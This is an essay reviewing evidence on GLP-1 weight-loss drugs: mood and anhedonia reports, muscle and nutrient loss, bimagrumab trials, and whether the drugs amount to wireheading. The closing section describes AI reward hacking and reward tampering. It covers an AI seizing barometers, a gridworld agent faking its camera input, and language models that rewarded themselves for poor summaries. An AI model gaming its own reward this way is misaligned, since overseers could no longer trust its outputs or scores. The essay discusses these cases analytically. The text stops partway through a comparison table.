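Randomized trials avoid the bias that arises when different kinds of patients get different drugs. Novo Nordisk funded an analysis in which Thomas Wadden of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues pooled data from 3,681 participants in four of the STEP trials of semaglutide. Semaglutide did not increase depressive symptoms, suicidal thoughts or suicidal behavior in people without known major mental disorders, according to Penn Medicine's *Penn study focuses on semaglutide and mental health impacts* (2024). *Psychiatric Safety of Tirzepatide in People With Obesity* (Wadden, Oquendo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar analysis of 4,056 participants in three of the SURMOUNT trials of tirzepatide. Some of its authors work for Eli Lilly.

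Both analyses used the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about nine symptoms of depression. People rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so the total ranges from 0 to 27. A score below 5 means few or no symptoms, and a score of 15 or more usually leads to a referral to a mental health professional. In the table, the average scores for semaglutide come from Physician's Weekly and the percentages from Alanazi and Alanazi.

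| | Semaglutide | Placebo in STEP | Tirzepatide | Placebo in SURMOUNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average PHQ-9 score at the start | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Average score after 68 or 72 weeks | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Had symptoms serious enough for referral during the trial | 2.8% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

Both drugs did better than placebo by about 0.6 points after adjustment, which is less than one step on one of the nine questions. That difference is too small to justify calling the drugs antidepressants. The average score on semaglutide didn't change, and the gap appeared because people on placebo got slightly worse. They may have been discouraged when they failed to lose weight and guessed that they weren't getting the drug.

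The questionnaire also asks about tiredness, sleep, appetite and feeling bad about oneself. Weight loss could improve some of these directly, and a person who stops overeating may score lower on the appetite question for that reason alone.

The results for suicidal thoughts were similarly reassuring. In the SURMOUNT trials, clinicians interviewed participants every four weeks, and 0.6% of people in each group reported such thoughts. Suicidal behavior, none of it fatal, occurred in 0.1% of people on tirzepatide and nobody on placebo. Only a few people were affected, and the tirzepatide group was more than twice as large, so we can conclude very little from the difference.

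However, a drug that is good for mood on average could still harm a few people. In SURMOUNT, 33 of the 2,806 people on tirzepatide reached a score of 15 or more at some point. At the placebo group's rate, about 65 would have reached it. If tirzepatide had caused serious depression in one person in 1,000, it would have caused about three of the 33 cases, and nobody could have told which ones.

Genetic evidence also favors the drugs. In Yang and colleagues' study, BMI-lowering variants near the GLP-1 receptor gene were linked to 18% lower odds of major depression and 39% lower odds of bipolar disorder for each one-point reduction in BMI. But as with addiction, this result depends on two variants that may not act through the receptor.

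### People with psychiatric illness

The trials mostly left out the people who might be at greatest risk. The SURMOUNT trials excluded anyone who had ever attempted suicide, and anyone with active or unstable major depression, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or another severe psychiatric illness in the previous two years. They also excluded people who, at screening, had a PHQ-9 depression score of 15 or more or significant suicidal thoughts. About a fifth of participants still reported some psychiatric history, so the results are not limited to people who have never had a mental illness.

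The STEP trials also excluded people with active major depression. According to *Predictors of treatment response to semaglutide for weight management*, researchers don't know how well GLP-1 drugs work for weight loss in people who are currently depressed.

There is somewhat more evidence for schizophrenia, because several antipsychotic drugs cause severe weight gain. *Potential Role of the Triple Receptor Agonist Retatrutide in Antipsychotic-Associated Metabolic Dysfunction* describes a 26-week randomized trial by Sass and colleagues in 73 adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder who were taking clozapine or olanzapine. People on 1 mg of semaglutide a week lost 9.2 kg more than those on placebo, and the two groups' psychiatric symptoms did not differ. All three people who left the trial because their psychosis got worse were on placebo, as were the two who left because of suicidal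 behavior. But the trial was small, used less than half the usual weight-loss dose and excluded people with suicidal behavior at the start.

In another pilot, *Management of obesity with semaglutide or metformin*, people with antipsychotic-induced weight gain took either semaglutide or metformin for 16 weeks. Psychiatric symptoms improved slightly in both groups. Participants knew which drug they were taking, and the researchers did not assign it at random, so the pilot offers only mild reassurance.

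### Reports of emotional flatness

*Ozempic may be reshaping the brain, scientists say*, a May 2026 Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes people on GLP-1 drugs who feel less pleasure and motivation and lose interest in hobbies or sex. These symptoms don't sound like ordinary depression. Lorenzo Leggio, who studies GLP-1 drugs and addiction at the US National Institutes of Health, told the Post that the drugs could affect basic behaviors such as eating and sex, but that the FDA had repeatedly reviewed the safety data without concluding that this was a widespread problem.

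Other users report the opposite. Grace Hamilton, a 28-year-old research participant at the University of Colorado, lost more than 100 pounds on GLP-1 drugs. She had taken various antidepressants since her teens and said she no longer needs them. Weight loss, better health and a change in the brain could each explain an experience like hers. As with posts about gambling and shopping, no one can tell from such accounts how common either experience is.

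Doctors have described a few cases of emotional flatness in more detail. Nadolsky, Kessel and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution of anhedonia-like symptoms in patients treated for obesity with tirzepatide*, report on three women who had lost a lot of weight on 15 mg a week, the highest dose. The symptoms appeared on that dose and eased when the women took less, so "resolution" in the title refers to improvement after they lowered the dose.

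The first woman, aged 62, lost her motivation to exercise and her interest in hobbies. Both improved markedly over four months on 10 mg. Frustrated that her weight loss had stalled, she went back up to 12.5 mg and later 15 mg. She lost no more weight, and her motivation quickly disappeared again. It improved when she returned to 10 mg and recovered completely on 5 mg.

The second, aged 36, had a history of depression but said this felt different. She called it "the mehs". She knew she should exercise but couldn't get herself to do it. A lower dose helped, and adding the antidepressant bupropion helped further.

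The third, aged 64, hadn't realized anything was wrong. She stopped tirzepatide for four weeks around an operation to remove loose skin and restarted on 7.5 mg. She then found she enjoyed preparing food and looked forward to exercise again. Looking back, she said she had "kind of felt flat" and had always hesitated over questions about depression on forms.

These accounts suggest a loss of wanting more than of liking, since the women mostly describe being unable to start things. The first woman's case is the most persuasive because the problem returned when she raised the dose. Undereating is a less likely cause, since her weight was stable when her motivation disappeared, and the second woman's motivation improved while she was still losing weight.

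But all three women knew their dose, and none completed a standard test of anhedonia. The second joined the clinic after reading an online discussion about anhedonia on tirzepatide, so expectation may have influenced her. Bupropion may account for part of her recovery. Three patients also can't show how common the problem is.

Alanazi and Alanazi's patient, a 54-year-old man with type 2 diabetes and no psychiatric history, had a more serious reaction to semaglutide pills. He started at 3 mg a day. His PHQ-9 depression score was 3 before treatment and 5 after four weeks. Two weeks after moving to 7 mg, he scored 18. He had lost interest in things that had always mattered to him, was sleeping more than ten hours on most nights and had passive thoughts of death. Two antidepressants brought his score down to 6 while he stayed on 7 mg.

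His doctors later stopped the semaglutide for two weeks, then restarted it at 3 mg with his consent and weekly checks. He kept taking the antidepressants. His score rose to 12 before his dose went back up to 7 mg, and it reached 17 two weeks after the increase. His doctors then stopped the drug for good, and four weeks later his score was 4.

A reaction that returns when a patient takes the drug again is usually good evidence that the drug caused it. The evidence is weaker here because he began to relapse on 3 mg, a dose that had not made him depressed the first time. Alanazi and Alanazi point out that two weeks was too short to clear the drug and that about a quarter of it remained. But the remaining drug doesn't explain the relapse well. Semaglutide has a half-life of one week, so if blood levels are proportional to the dose, he would have had only about 40% as much in his blood when he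 scored 12 as when he was well on 7 mg and the same antidepressants. Semaglutide may still have caused both episodes, but depression also often returns by itself.

In *New-onset depersonalization–derealization syndrome following semaglutide therapy* (2026), Prasad, Sharma and colleagues describe a different kind of detachment. A week after her second 0.5 mg injection, a 42-year-old woman began to have episodes in which she felt she was watching herself from outside her body. They stopped within four weeks of her last dose. Her doctors did not try the drug again, so coincidence is harder to rule out.

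### Measuring pleasure and effort

The large trials could easily have missed this kind of flatness. Only one of the nine PHQ-9 questions covers interest or pleasure, and none covers sexual desire. Someone who felt no interest in anything nearly every day, but had no other symptoms, would score 3, which counts as few or no symptoms of depression. If this happened to one person in 20, the average score would rise by only 0.15 points. A small improvement in sleep or energy across the whole group would more than offset that rise.

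All four randomized studies in Lubo and colleagues' review measured depression with this questionnaire. Three also used a structured interview about suicidal thoughts and behavior, which isn't designed to detect anhedonia either.

Some smaller experiments have measured effort or pleasure more directly. In Hanssen's handgrip experiment, people squeezed for money or food after a single low dose of liraglutide. Other studies have asked people on GLP-1 drugs how much they like certain foods. Neither approach shows whether someone on a full dose for a year still enjoys music or seeing friends. The drugs are also partly meant to make people want food less, so that effect isn't evidence of a general loss of pleasure.

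A better trial would measure how hard people work for rewards other than food and how much they enjoy everyday activities, both before treatment and after several months on different doses. It could also recruit people who already feel flat on a high dose and randomly assign them to stay on it or take a lower one, without telling them which. If the high dose is responsible, those on the lower dose should recover more often. The result would matter more as higher doses and stronger drugs come into use.

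### The brain scans of 13 young women

The Washington Post report also describes a study in which Allison Shapiro and colleagues at the University of Colorado scanned the brains of 13 teenagers and young women before and after treatment with GLP-1 drugs for polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder. Within a few months, connectivity had increased in the salience network, a group of brain regions that helps direct attention. Shapiro said the team hadn't expected this and "really don't know what it means".

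In scans like these, connectivity usually means how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together. An increase does not show that new nerve fibers have grown, and it is not obviously good or bad. It might mean that the brain is better at noticing what matters, or that it is working harder to do the same job.

The report mentions no untreated comparison group, and teenagers' brains change as they grow up, so any changes in the scans might partly reflect normal development. The drugs can also change weight, blood sugar and hormone levels, any of which might affect the brain. With only 13 participants, one or two unusual scans could noticeably shift the average. The report doesn't link the scans to how the participants felt, so the scans are not evidence that the drugs dulled or improved anyone's emotions.

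Other imaging studies are inconclusive. *Central nervous system effects of GLP-1 receptor agonists*, a review of scans in people, found that the effects of longer treatment on connectivity varied between studies. *Semaglutide and Taste in Women With Obesity and Polycystic Ovary Syndrome*, a placebo-controlled trial, also studied women with this syndrome. Semaglutide weakened the response to pictures of food in the putamen, a region involved in movement and reward, and strengthened the response to a sweet drink in part of the parietal cortex. The placebo group makes this trial better evidence that the drug caused the changes, but the changes concern food and taste, not mood.

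Shapiro hopes to collect more scans of young people and find out whether the changes last after they stop the drugs. It would also help to scan a placebo group and ask everyone about their mood and motivation at each visit.

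## What happens when suppressed hunger stops tracking what the body needs?

When people eat too little, they normally get hungrier until they eat more. A GLP-1 drug suppresses this hunger regardless of how much energy the person has stored, because it keeps signaling fullness whether or not they have eaten. This is mostly a benefit for someone carrying 45 kg of fat, who already has energy to draw on. But the drug can also suppress hunger in someone who is thin, ill or barely eating and needs more food.

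Fat is also only one kind of reserve. It can supply energy for months, but the body has no separate store of protein and breaks down muscle when it runs short. The body's store of thiamine (vitamin B1) can run out within weeks. Hunger doesn't reliably track either one, but people who eat enough to satisfy it usually get enough protein and vitamins too. Someone on a GLP-1 drug can have plenty of fat, feel no hunger and still be malnourished.

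### How much of the lost weight is lean

Anyone who loses a lot of weight loses some lean mass as well as fat. Lean mass includes muscle, organs, connective tissue and water, but scan studies usually exclude bone mineral from it. Most trials measure it with dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA), a scan that separates fat, lean tissue and bone but can't tell muscle from liver or water.

The main weight-loss trials scanned only a small share of their participants. *Impact of Semaglutide on Body Composition in Adults With Overweight or Obesity* (Wilding, Batterham and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 140 people from STEP 1. *Body composition changes during weight reduction with tirzepatide in the SURMOUNT-1 study* (Look, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 160 people and pooled the three tirzepatide dose groups. The table adds the semaglutide group from BELIEVE, a newer trial described in *Bimagrumab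 plus semaglutide alone or in combination for the treatment of obesity* (Heymsfield, Aronne and colleagues, 2026). The STEP 1 figures in kilograms come from the review *Antiobesity Medications for Older Adults*.

| Trial and treatment | Fat lost | Lean mass lost | Lean share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEP 1, semaglutide 2.4 mg, 68 weeks | 10.4 kg | 6.9 kg | 40% |
| BELIEVE, semaglutide 2.4 mg, 48 weeks | 9.6 kg | 3.9 kg | 29% |
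| SURMOUNT-1, tirzepatide, 72 weeks | 15.9 kg | 5.6 kg | 26% |
| SURMOUNT-1, placebo, 72 weeks | 3.6 kg | 1.2 kg | 25% |

The percentages Wilding and colleagues reported for STEP 1 imply smaller losses, about 8.2 kg of fat and 5.1 kg of lean mass, but lean mass makes up nearly the same share of the total loss.

The table is weak evidence that tirzepatide preserves muscle better than semaglutide, because the lean share of weight loss differs more between the two semaglutide trials (first and second rows) than between semaglutide and tirzepatide in the second and third rows. People who start with more fat usually lose a smaller share of their weight as lean mass, and the people scanned in STEP 1 had an average BMI of 34.8, compared with 37 to 38 in the other two trials. Diet, exercise and the type of scanner can also affect the result.

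Some of the lost lean mass isn't muscle. Fat tissue contains water and connective tissue, so when it shrinks, DXA counts part of the loss as lean. In *Early Body-Composition Trajectory During Tirzepatide Treatment for Obesity*, patients lost 3.35 kg of fat-free mass in 12 weeks, along with 2.46 kg of body water, about three-quarters as much. We can't tell from these figures whether they lost muscle or just fluid, because muscle is itself about three-quarters water, and the study's method, which passes a weak electric current through the body, generally calculates fat-free mass from the water it detects.

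*Effect of Semaglutide on Thigh Skeletal Muscle Volume* (Hjelmesæth, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) used MRI to measure muscle directly in 55 people from STEP UP, the trial of the 7.2 mg dose. The semaglutide group lost 17.4% of their weight and 10.0% of their thigh muscle. The fat content of the remaining muscle fell by 0.56 percentage points, which is probably good for the muscle. A year of aging normally adds about 0.11 points. But only six people were on placebo, so the comparison between the groups is very rough.

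### What a 15 kg loss means

Heymsfield and colleagues estimate that lean mass makes up about 25–40% of the weight people lose, whether through diet, drugs or surgery. Someone who weighs 100 kg, with 54 kg of lean mass, and loses 15 kg would therefore lose 3.75 to 6 kg of lean mass, leaving 48 to 50.25 kg. Lean mass would still rise as a share of their body weight, from 54% to between 56% and 59%.

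In STEP 1, Wilding and colleagues found a similar rise in the lean share of body weight, of three percentage points, and described it as an improvement in body composition. Such a rise is almost guaranteed, though, because it happens whenever lean tissue makes up less of the lost weight than of the whole body. It is still good news for someone whose muscles now have a lighter body to move, but it doesn't show that they have enough muscle to get up after a fall.

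For each kilogram of weight lost, the drugs seem to cause no more loss of lean mass than dieting does. In SURMOUNT-1, where all participants received advice on diet and exercise, lean mass made up about a quarter of the weight lost on both tirzepatide and placebo. But people on the drugs lose much more weight, so they lose more lean mass in total. A meta-analysis of randomized trials, *Effect of GLP-1 receptor agonists at doses for obesity management*, found that people on semaglutide lost 5.4 kg more lean mass than people in the control groups.

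In *The Ethics of Ozempic and Wegovy*, Ryan and Savulescu (2025) accept that the loss of lean mass makes semaglutide unsuitable for some patients. But they point out that limiting access could push people toward more aggressive treatments such as bariatric surgery, which commonly causes nutritional deficiencies.

### Strength and everyday function

On average, people on the drugs don't seem to get weaker in the first year or so. *Impact of Semaglutide on fat mass, lean mass and muscle function* (2025) reports on SEMALEAN, a French study of 115 patients with obesity. The patients averaged 127 kg, and those who completed the study lost 12.7% of their weight in a year, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Their grip strength rose by 4.5 kg, and the share with sarcopenic obesity (obesity with low muscle mass or strength) fell from 49% to 33%, according to the review *Beyond efficacy*.

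SEMALEAN had no placebo group, which matters because people get better at these tests with practice. In BELIEVE, grip strength rose by 2.2 kg on semaglutide and 1.7 kg on placebo. In STEP UP, the number of times people could stand from a chair in 30 seconds rose from 13 to 15 in both groups. Hjelmesæth and colleagues acknowledge that the chair test has another weakness, which is that a lighter person has less to lift, so their score can improve even if their legs are no stronger.

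Participants' own reports are similarly reassuring. In SURMOUNT-1, people taking tirzepatide reported better physical function than those taking placebo. In BELIEVE, scores on one questionnaire improved equally on semaglutide and placebo.

It is less clear whether people lose more muscle than their smaller bodies can spare. Naveed Sattar led an MRI study of people with type 2 diabetes. He said in the University of Glasgow's *Revealing the impact of tirzepatide treatment on muscle composition* that the change in muscle volume on tirzepatide appeared to match the difference between people in the general population whose weights differ by a similar amount. In STEP UP, muscle volume fell by about a third of a standard deviation relative to people of the same sex and size. This suggests a slightly larger loss than expected, but the fall did not differ significantly from the change on placebo.

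### Protein, vitamins and water

Babazadeh, Therrien and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in food cravings, dietary quality, body composition, and dietary intake*, studied what people eat when they take the drugs without help from a dietitian. Of the 43 obesity clinic patients they followed from the start of treatment with semaglutide or tirzepatide, 28 completed the 24-week study. By the end, patients reported eating about 255 fewer calories a day. The proportions of protein, fat and carbohydrate had barely changed, so they seem to have eaten smaller amounts of a similar diet.

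Protein intake averaged 0.90 g per kilogram of body weight a day, above the 0.8 g recommended for healthy adults but below the 1.2–1.6 g that specialists increasingly advise during weight loss. A 90 kg person eating at that average would get 81 g a day instead of 108–144 g. Intake of iron, zinc, magnesium, potassium, folate and several other B vitamins also fell. Lower intake isn't itself a deficiency, but it leaves less margin if someone starts vomiting or stops eating for a few days.

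Food records are also an unreliable source for any of these figures. In BELIEVE, people on placebo reported cutting more calories at week 48 (399 a day) than people on semaglutide (317 a day), although the semaglutide group had lost more than four times as much weight. Patients who feel no hunger may be unable to tell their doctor accurately how little they are eating.

Dehydration is a more immediate risk. People get some of their water from food, and nausea makes it harder to drink. In the BELIEVE trial, 36% of people on the 2.4 mg dose of semaglutide had diarrhea and 16% vomited, compared with 5% and 2% on placebo. The FDA label for Wegovy warns that losing too much fluid this way can injure the kidneys.

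The most serious deficiency doctors have reported is a lack of thiamine, which can cause Wernicke's encephalopathy. This brain disorder causes confusion, unsteady walking and abnormal eye movements, though many patients don't have all three. *Wernicke's Encephalopathy Following Semaglutide Treatment for Obesity* reviews six cases. The patients were typically middle-aged and had nausea, vomiting, constipation or loss of appetite before their neurological symptoms began. One recovered fully, four had lasting cognitive damage and one died.

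Six published cases among millions of users suggest that this is rare, although doctors may miss some cases and never publish others. The risk is probably higher for heavy drinkers, who are often short of thiamine already. *Longitudinal 18F-Fluorodeoxyglucose Positron Emission Tomography (18F-FDG PET) Findings in Korsakoff Syndrome*, which describes a similar case after rapid weight loss on tirzepatide, makes this point about people with alcohol use disorder. The risk therefore matters when GLP-1 drugs are used to reduce drinking.

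### People with less to spare

Older people start with less muscle and find it harder to rebuild. A 45-year-old might not notice losing 4 kg of lean mass, but the same loss could leave an 80-year-old unable to climb stairs. In SURMOUNT-1, people aged 65 and over lost about the same proportions of fat and lean mass on tirzepatide as younger people. But the participants who were scanned were 46 on average, and too few were 65 or over to test this well. *Antiobesity Medications for Older Adults* describes a study in which older people on liraglutide kept their muscle, but it had only nine participants, who lost just 2 kg. A trial of semaglutide in older adults will measure lean mass, grip strength and walking distance, according to *Impact of Incretin-Based Therapy on Skeletal Muscle Health*.

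Bone loss is another concern at this age. In BELIEVE, bone density at the hip fell by 2.1% on semaglutide and 0.8% on placebo over 48 weeks. Heymsfield and colleagues suggest this happens because a lighter body puts less load on the skeleton. The loss may be harmless at 47, the average age in the trial, but it may matter more for someone whose bones are already fragile.

Hardly anyone has studied these drugs for weight loss in people who aren't overweight, since the main trials required a BMI of at least 30, or at least 27 with a related condition. Louis Aronne, an obesity specialist who works on the trials, told MDedge that people with a BMI of 27 to 30 lost at most about 18% of their weight on tirzepatide and might not need the highest dose. An 18% loss would take someone from a BMI of 27 to a healthy 22, but would leave someone who started at 22 underweight, at 18. Nobody knows whether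 a person who starts at 22 would lose that much, but they would get no warning from the drug if they did.

Suppressing hunger is riskier for people with eating disorders. People with anorexia nervosa restrict their food even when they are severely underweight, and for some of them hunger is one of the last things that still pushes them to eat. A GLP-1 drug could make starving easier, which is physically dangerous whether or not they would endorse the wish to starve on reflection. In bulimia, the drug's side effects could add to the fluid and salts a person loses by vomiting, and a doctor could mistake self-induced vomiting for a side effect.

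A minimum BMI would keep out only some of these patients. A person can have the same fears and habits as someone with anorexia, and lose weight dangerously fast, while still weighing more than average. Patients who buy the drugs online may also be able to overstate their weight. By contrast, a GLP-1 drug might help people with binge eating disorder, where the goal is to eat less during binges, but the studies so far are small. There is no good estimate of how many people with eating disorders take these drugs. Babazadeh and colleagues, for example, excluded people with significant psychiatric conditions.

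### Replacing the missing signal

If people no longer feel hungry when they eat too little, they and their doctors need other ways to check that they are eating enough. When someone is losing weight too fast or barely eating, the obvious remedy is to lower the dose, which should bring back some hunger, but this works slowly with a weekly drug. A person who stops semaglutide because they can't keep food down still has about half of it in their blood a week later.

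People with a protein target eat to reach a set amount instead of following their hunger, so they have to eat even when they don't feel like it. There is some evidence that a target helps. In Babazadeh and colleagues' study, people who ate more protein lost less muscle, but the link was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out one influential participant. The researchers also estimated muscle using an electric current rather than scans.

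Resistance training is the best-supported way to keep muscle during ordinary weight loss, but researchers have hardly tested it with GLP-1 drugs. The review *Optimizing Weight Loss in the GLP-1 Era* describes a trial by Lundgren and colleagues as the closest evidence. In that trial, people who had lost weight on a low-calorie diet then received liraglutide, an exercise program, both or neither. The combination was better than either treatment alone at keeping the weight off in a healthy way. However, the trial did not isolate the effect of resistance training, and liraglutide causes much less weight loss than the newer drugs.

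Blood tests can detect low iron or folate but not muscle loss, for which a grip or chair-stand test is more useful. A yearly blood test would not help someone who runs out of thiamine after three weeks of vomiting, so doctors need to ask about vomiting and give thiamine early, without waiting for a test result. Someone has to remember to do all these checks, whereas hunger normally works automatically.

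### Bimagrumab

Another approach is to protect muscle with a second drug. Bimagrumab, an experimental antibody, blocks the activin type II receptors through which the body's own proteins, such as myostatin, limit muscle growth. Blocking these receptors makes muscle grow and fat tissue release more of its fat. In an earlier trial in people with type 2 diabetes, bimagrumab alone reduced fat mass by 20.5% and increased lean mass by 3.6% in 48 weeks, according to *A glimpse into the pipeline of anti-obesity medication development*.

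BELIEVE tested bimagrumab with and without semaglutide in 507 adults with obesity, or overweight and a related condition. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, which received different doses of either drug, both or neither. Those on bimagrumab received an infusion every 12 weeks. The table shows the average changes after 48 weeks on the higher dose of each drug.

| | Placebo | Bimagrumab | Semaglutide | Both |
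|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | −3.3 kg | −9.3 kg | −14.2 kg | −17.8 kg |
| Fat | −1.9 kg | −8.6 kg | −9.6 kg | −15.6 kg |
| Lean mass | −0.5 kg | +0.4 kg | −3.9 kg | −1.3 kg |
| Grip strength | +1.7 kg | +3.6 kg | +2.2 kg | +2.3 kg |

Adding bimagrumab to semaglutide cut the loss of lean mass by two-thirds and increased fat loss by 6 kg. This is strong evidence that people can lose a lot of fat without losing a lot of lean mass. It is weaker evidence that they benefit from keeping the lean mass, because grip strength rose by almost the same amount with and without bimagrumab. One group, which took the higher dose of bimagrumab with less semaglutide, did gain significantly more grip strength than the placebo group, but with eight treatment groups to compare, that could easily be chance.

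The combination also had more side effects. Muscle spasms affected 64% of people on the higher doses of both drugs and acne affected 53%, compared with 9% for each on semaglutide alone. Bone density at the hip fell about as much with the combination as with semaglutide alone. After 72 weeks, LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, had risen about 18% on bimagrumab alone, was unchanged on the combination, and had fallen 9% on semaglutide alone.

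Bimagrumab doesn't seem to affect how much people eat, so it can't replace hunger as a warning. A patient taking it with a GLP-1 drug might keep their muscle and still run short of thiamine or water.

### When the weight returns

Most people who stop a GLP-1 drug regain much of the weight, and the regained weight may contain a higher proportion of fat than the weight they lost. There is little direct evidence of this for GLP-1 drugs, but studies of dieting suggest that fat can return more readily than muscle, particularly in older women.

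Suppose someone loses 15 kg, including 5 kg of lean mass, and then regains 15 kg, including only 3 kg of lean mass. They weigh the same as at the start but have 2 kg less lean mass and 2 kg more fat. If they repeat the cycle with the same results, the difference doubles. People who stop and restart because of cost, shortages or side effects could therefore end up worse off at the same weight than if they had never taken the drug.

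Hunger should return as the drug leaves the body, but it will not restore lost muscle by itself, because people also need to exercise to turn some of the extra food into muscle. Continuing resistance training and eating enough protein after stopping the drug would be sensible, although nobody seems to have tested how much muscle this saves once the weight starts to come back.

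## Is taking a GLP-1 drug a form of wireheading?

Whether taking a GLP-1 drug is wireheading depends on what the person wants from it. The drug signals that food has arrived when it hasn't, so taking it is wireheading if the goal is to be fed. If the goal is better long-term health, the same injection can be a real step towards it. A heroin user can also name a goal that heroin serves, so this test may seem to excuse anything, but semaglutide differs from heroin in other ways too. Taking it doesn't seem to make people crave more of it, and they usually take it for its effect on their weight or blood sugar rather than for the signal.

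### Rats with electrodes

The idea of wireheading goes back to an experiment in the early 1950s. The psychologist James Olds put a rat with an electrode in its brain in an open area and pressed a button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) then reported that the stimulation acted as a reward.

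*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviews experiments in which rats could stimulate their own brains by stepping on a pedal. When the pedal did nothing, they stepped on it no more than about five times an hour after the first hour. With an electrode in the most rewarding area, they stepped on it up to 7,000 times an hour. One rat kept up a rate of more than 2,000 an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again. To reach the pedal, well-fed rats would cross a floor that shocked their feet, and they put up with more pain than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours would bear for food.

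Some electrodes had a weaker effect. With one in part of the forebrain, a rat that pressed the pedal 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session still pressed it only 1,000 times when it had access for 24 hours.

Olds used these results to argue against the theory that reward is only the reduction of a drive, since strongly stimulating some parts of the brain was itself rewarding. Stimulation at one site made a rat eat almost 50% more, and the rat pressed the pedal more than 1,000 times an hour to get it. A GLP-1 drug does nearly the reverse. It reduces the drive to eat, and the injection itself probably brings almost no reward.

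### A goal and the channel that measures it

Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, defines wireheading for AI systems in a way that also works for people. An agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow channel that is supposed to measure a goal, instead of moving towards the goal, and the channel then stops measuring the goal.

Armstrong's example is an AI system meant to raise air pressure. If it takes control of the world's barometers, or builds a small dome around each one and pumps in air, it is wireheading. If it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, that is a disaster but not clearly wireheading, because the system changed the whole atmosphere and not just the instruments. The boundary isn't sharp, since the domes could grow and merge until they covered the planet.

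Real AI systems can do this too. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained small language models to summarize news articles and, in one condition, used each model's own grade as its reward. One model ended up giving itself almost full marks while its summaries scored about 0.05 out of 1 on an outside measure. The same model scored about 0.20 when trained with that measure as its reward.

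Taking semaglutide would be wireheading by Armstrong's definition if the person's goal were to be fed. The drug supplies no energy or nutrients and makes the person eat less, so it moves them away from that goal. The satiety channel is narrow, because a few milligrams a week acting on one type of receptor can change how much a person eats. The channel also stops measuring food, since the drug's signal doesn't depend on meals.

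The pathway that GLP-1 drugs act on may not normally track food intake. In mice, the drugs seem to work largely through neurons with no detectable role in ordinary eating. If the same is true in people, the drugs may be adding a new signal more than falsifying an existing one.

Now suppose the goal is long-term health, which hunger measures poorly. Someone with obesity and type 2 diabetes who loses 15% of their weight and controls their blood sugar better has changed their body as well as their hunger. If their health improves as a result, the drug has moved them towards the goal, so taking it is not wireheading. The same drug moves a thin person away from the goal if it makes them underweight.

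Some people mainly want relief from food noise. For Paul Ford, the quiet was part of the success as well as a measure of it.

Armstrong also separates wireheading from a wider problem, sometimes called Goodhart's curse, in which someone pursues a proxy at the expense of the real goal. Teaching to the test, for example, can narrow what students learn, but they still learn something, and the school hasn't taken control of the marking. Body weight is also a proxy, in this case for health. Someone who keeps raising their dose to lose weight, while losing muscle they need, has this wider problem, but they would be wireheading their weight only if they tampered with the scale.

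### Tampering with rewards and tampering with inputs

An AI system that learns from rewards needs information about the world and a function that turns that information into a reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between tampering with the function and tampering with its inputs. In the paper's main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, gaining a point for each diamond in a goal area and losing one for each rock there. The agent tampers with the function if it changes the rule so that rocks earn points too, and with the inputs if it covers its camera with pictures of diamonds.

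A GLP-1 drug could tamper with an input to the function by making the brain overestimate how much energy the body has, or with the function itself by lowering the set point or making all food less rewarding. Experiments have not yet shown which it does.

Everitt and colleagues say that input tampering begins when an agent changes the relation between its observations and the world by more than the designers intended. A robot that turns its head to change what its camera shows is using the camera normally. Nobody designed the human body, so we have to use a signal's natural range in place of an intended one. Drinking a glass of water before dinner stretches the stomach without supplying energy, but it stretches it no more than food would, so it is not tampering by this standard. Taking semaglutide is tampering, because the drug's signal lasts far longer than any meal's.

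However, the agents in these examples tamper to get more reward, whereas semaglutide makes food less rewarding. Someone who wanted as much reward as possible from eating would instead look for a drug that made every meal as satisfying as the first after a fast.

Some writers define "wireheading" more narrowly. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves the word for direct interference with the reward signal that a learning system receives, for example by dopamine agonists, which activate dopamine receptors. It classifies virtual reality as input tampering and meditation as a change to the reward function. By this narrower definition, semaglutide probably isn't wireheading, because it acts on GLP-1 receptors and its effects on dopamine are indirect and mixed.

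### Whose goal counts?

Armstrong accepts that wireheading exists only relative to a goal. If two AI systems compete for the highest score in a game and nobody cares how they get it, a system that manipulates the score does what its designers want. With a person, it is less obvious whose goal counts. Evolution shaped hunger to keep bodies fed, a doctor may want to lower a patient's blood sugar, and the patient may want to climb stairs without getting out of breath.

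This seems to make the charge of wireheading too easy to escape. A heroin user could say their goal was to feel good, and a person starving themselves could say their goal was to be thin.

One way to prevent this is to use a standard that the person can't choose. In an essay on animals and artificial minds, Tomasik defines wireheading as faking reward signals, which evolved to motivate behavior that helps organisms survive and reproduce. Using heroin then counts as wireheading, no matter what the user says. But what is bad for reproduction isn't always bad for the person. Couples who use contraception get the pleasure of sex without the children it evolved to produce, and most people don't think these couples are making a mistake.

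A better way is to look for evidence that the person has the goal they name. That goal should have influenced what they did before they took the drug, and they should be willing to stop if the drug doesn't help. Ford passes the first check easily, since he had tried many other ways to control his eating. Someone who says they take semaglutide for their health, but would keep taking it while fainting and losing strength, probably has another goal.

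The heroin user may well pass both checks. If they want only to feel good, and heroin achieves that, they are not wireheading relative to that goal. But this is a poor defense of heroin, which can still ruin their health, work and friendships. Wireheading is one way to miss a goal, so a person can avoid it and still pursue a goal that isn't worth having.

### The electrode, heroin, insulin and semaglutide

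Four further questions help to separate semaglutide from clearer cases.

| | Rat's electrode | Heroin | Insulin for diabetes | Semaglutide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the signal itself the end sought? | Yes | Usually, or relief from withdrawal | No | Sometimes, as relief from hunger or food noise |
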